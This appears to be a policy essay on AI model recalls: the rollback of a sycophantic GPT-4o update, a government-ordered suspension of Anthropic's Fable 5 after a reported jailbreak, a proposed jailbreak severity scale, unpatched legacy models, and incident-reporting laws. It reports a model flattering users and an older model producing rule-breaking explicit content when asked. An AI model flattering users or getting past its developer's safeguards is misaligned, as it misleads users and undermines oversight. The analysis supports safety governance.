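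Some of the expert testers who chat with each OpenAI model before launch had noticed that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly reported flattery, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the model's good metrics over these vague objections, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

It is easier to tell in hindsight whether testers' unease about an update was justified. If testers feel uneasy about half of all updates and most of those turn out to be harmless, their unease is weak evidence that any one update is faulty. OpenAI could learn how much weight to give testers' objections by recording them before every launch and later counting how many correctly predicted a fault.

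After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when trials with users look good. It added tests for flattery to its launch process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an optional early trial for some updates. It promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced the withdrawn update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

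The launch of GPT-6 Luna in October 2026 tested these promises. This time the scores on the under-18 tests were bad, but staff who read the failures found them mostly minor, and OpenAI launched the model. Both decisions may have been reasonable given what the company knew, but each time it believed the evidence that favoured launching. It doesn't always do so, as it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks before Luna's launch.

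### The recall of Claude Fable 5

OpenAI chose to withdraw its update, but Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 because of a government order, less than four days after launching it on June 9, 2026.

Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI*. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

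On Friday afternoon the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. A formal letter followed at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

The letter imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using either model anywhere. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Nationality is a strange basis for containing a jailbreak, since American criminals could use it as easily as foreign criminals could. In O'Brien and colleagues' terms, the government chose to limit users but in practice caused a shutdown. Limiting an ability instead, for example by sending every cybersecurity question to the older Claude Opus 4.8, would have left Fable 5 available to people writing reports.

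Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It said that probably no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

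The government's account makes Anthropic look careless. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Sacks said they then issued the order reluctantly, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Other officials told Politico they spent hours asking for cooperation. A source close to Anthropic said the company had no earlier warning of a national security threat. The two sides talked before the letter arrived, so their dispute is mainly about how much the government explained and how seriously Anthropic took it.

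Amazon has said less. It told reporters that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable 5, but Nolan could not establish whether the researchers had tested the model at the government's request. In Amazon's public statement on the model's return, *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, AWS security chief Amy Herzog praises Anthropic's cooperation and says that Amazon's testers helped improve the safeguards, but she doesn't mention Jassy's call.

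Officials may have had other reasons. Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. That would help explain the hurry, but no evidence has become public, and Anthropic said that officials never raised this suspicion. The National Security Agency had reportedly wanted emergency controls before the launch, and the administration was already fighting Anthropic over a Pentagon contract. Sacks denied that the contract was a factor.

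On the technical question, the evidence favours Anthropic. Much weaker models later reproduced the findings in Amazon's report, and Anthropic says that government testers found both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. On June 12, officials did not have those results, but they did have a warning from a respected company about a three-day-old model, so a pause of a day or two to check the warning would have been defensible. The controls lasted 18 days, which is much harder to defend because anyone with access to the weaker models could have quickly tested whether they reproduced the findings.

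### The return, and what it cost

The government approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on July 1 and promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible.

The model came back with a new safety classifier that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic adds that when the technique does get through, the reply may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers one technique that Anthropic already knew about, so it doesn't measure how well the model resists jailbreaks in general.

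Anthropic hasn't published how many more harmless coding requests the classifier blocks beyond those Fable 5's wide safety margin already caught. If programmers sent 10 million harmless requests a day and the share blocked rose from 1% to 1.5%, they would face 50,000 more interruptions daily. Each interruption inconveniences the user only slightly, but the benefit is also small if the technique only unlocked help that people could get elsewhere. A developer that announces a block rate should also publish the false alarm rate.

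### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about how serious the jailbreak was, and the two sides had no agreed way to measure this. Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale that scores jailbreaks on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can get the same help from existing tools | It greatly speeds up even experts |
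| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain gets CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Assessors may raise the final level, for example if no quick fix exists, but may not lower it.

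A jailbreak's severity level can change even if the model doesn't. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that was made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell before any other tool could would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today, because every security scanner detects the flaw. The level can also rise if someone publishes the jailbreak technique, which makes it easier to find. Developers should therefore date each score and reassess it when rival models improve.

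Based on Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak that led to the recall would score at or near zero for capability gain. An official who thought it unlocked something unique to Fable 5 would score it much higher. The scale can't settle who is right, but it makes clear that they disagree about whether other models can do the same tasks, which both sides can test.

Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide its own responses. It promises to start temporary measures for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. The draft names no outside body to do the scoring, which is a weakness because a developer whose product might be withdrawn has a reason to score low. The ban on lowering a level doesn't help if the original scores were too low. Government testers could score each serious jailbreak separately and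 publish their scores beside the developer's. A government could then commit to considering a recall only for jailbreaks at the top level, which would give companies some of the predictability that Anthropic asked for.

The scale covers only cybersecurity. It would have been no help with GPT-4o, where users met the fault in ordinary conversations.

### What people lose

Withdrawing the GPT-4o update disrupted users little because they got back the version they had been using a week earlier. A recall can do much more harm when other products depend on the model. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break those products, and that in some industries people could die. They contrast this with two early withdrawals. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days, before many people had come to rely on either.

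Fable 5 had been available for about as long as Galactica, but organisations now adopt new models much faster. According to Nolan, the British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had already been using Fable 5, though it is unclear how heavily they relied on it. Some organisations may have adopted it without deciding to, through tools that automatically switch to the newest model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns about such tools in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

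Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers had an obvious substitute. But Greenberg Traurig advises them to check whether their contracts, data rules and testing procedures allow the switch before making it. A hospital that needs four weeks to approve a replacement would still have been reviewing it when Fable 5 came back. It would do better to approve a backup in advance and run a small share of its routine work on it every month, so that staff know it works. A backup from another company is harder to set up than one from the same developer, but it also protects against an order aimed at a single developer.

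Developers can have good reason to pause a model quickly despite these costs. Suppose staff think there is a 10% chance that a reported fault is real, and that a real one would seriously injure 50 people a day. Taking the model down for two days while they check prevents ten serious injuries on average. If the fault turns out not to be real, keeping the model down any longer prevents no injuries and deprives users of a tool that some of them need. The argument for acting quickly therefore supports a short pause with a deadline for reviewing the evidence.

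### Older versions left in service

A developer can roll back a model only if it still has an earlier version it can run, which is one good reason to keep old models. Customers may also want to keep using an old model. For example, a bank may have spent months testing one for a particular task, and a newer model that is better on average may still do that task worse. Researchers need old models to repeat experiments.

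Price often isn't the reason for keeping or replacing an older model. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Opus 4.6* labels that model "legacy" and recommends moving to Opus 5, though the two cost the same. Attachment can matter too. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available because many users and researchers find it particularly compelling. The company also interviews models about their retirement and tries to honour the preferences they express.

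A fix to the newest model doesn't automatically reach older ones. Scott reports that Opus 4.6 produced explicit sexual content in response to all ten direct requests, although Anthropic's rules forbid it. The model was still handling about 1.17 million requests through programmers' software on one day in August 2026. A researcher who reported the problem received only automated replies. Explicit text is a fairly mild harm for adults, and this is a single secondhand account of a small test. But the same gap could leave an old model open to prompt injections that its successor resists, and customers who read about the successor's results may assume they are protected.

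Developers could run new safety classifiers in front of old models, which would reduce this risk without forcing anyone to switch. Customers would still get the answers they had tested, except those the classifier blocked. When a classifier cannot catch a fault, the developer should set a date for retiring the model and tell customers why.

### What developers must report

Public authorities often learn of a fault from the press or, as with Fable 5, from another company. New laws require developers to tell the authorities directly. The table shows the situation for ChatGPT in early December 2026.

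| Rule | What it requires | Does it apply to ChatGPT now? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Report a critical safety incident within 72 hours | No, it starts on January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful models | Report serious incidents without undue delay | Yes, for the models behind it that the Act classes as having systemic risk |
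| EU Digital Services Act, extra duties for very large services | Assess and reduce risks, undergo audits, give researchers data | The EU has designated it, but the duties are not due until January 2027 |

The state laws concern catastrophes. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes deaths or injuries that result from the theft of a model or from its developer losing control of it. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes serious harm to someone's health. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents without "undue delay", and a code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed sets deadlines for the first report, ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to ten for a death.

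Neither withdrawal would clearly have required a report. The GPT-4o update came before these duties took effect, and flattery isn't a critical safety incident under California's law. In the EU, flattery could count as a serious incident if it seriously harmed someone's mental health, but OpenAI would have to learn of the case and link it to the model. Anthropic said on June 12 that it knew of no harmful result from a jailbreak of Fable 5. Reporting rules like these will therefore miss many faults that matter on a free tier, where a large number of people may each suffer a small harm.

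The Digital Services Act's strictest duties depend on audience size, so they apply even if nothing has gone wrong. A service qualifies for them when it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million, more than three times the threshold. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first chatbot in that category, and gave OpenAI four months to comply (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The Act's general duties for search engines have covered ChatGPT since 2024.

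It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the new duties will cover. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) describe them as applying to its search function, and expect many questions to remain open until the Commission begins supervision. The Act requires very large services to consider serious effects on users' mental well-being, and to assess new features before launch if they are likely to have a critical impact on such risks. An update like the one to GPT-4o might need that assessment if it changed how ChatGPT presents search results. If the duties don't cover conversations that don't use search, OpenAI could make the same change to those conversations without an assessment.
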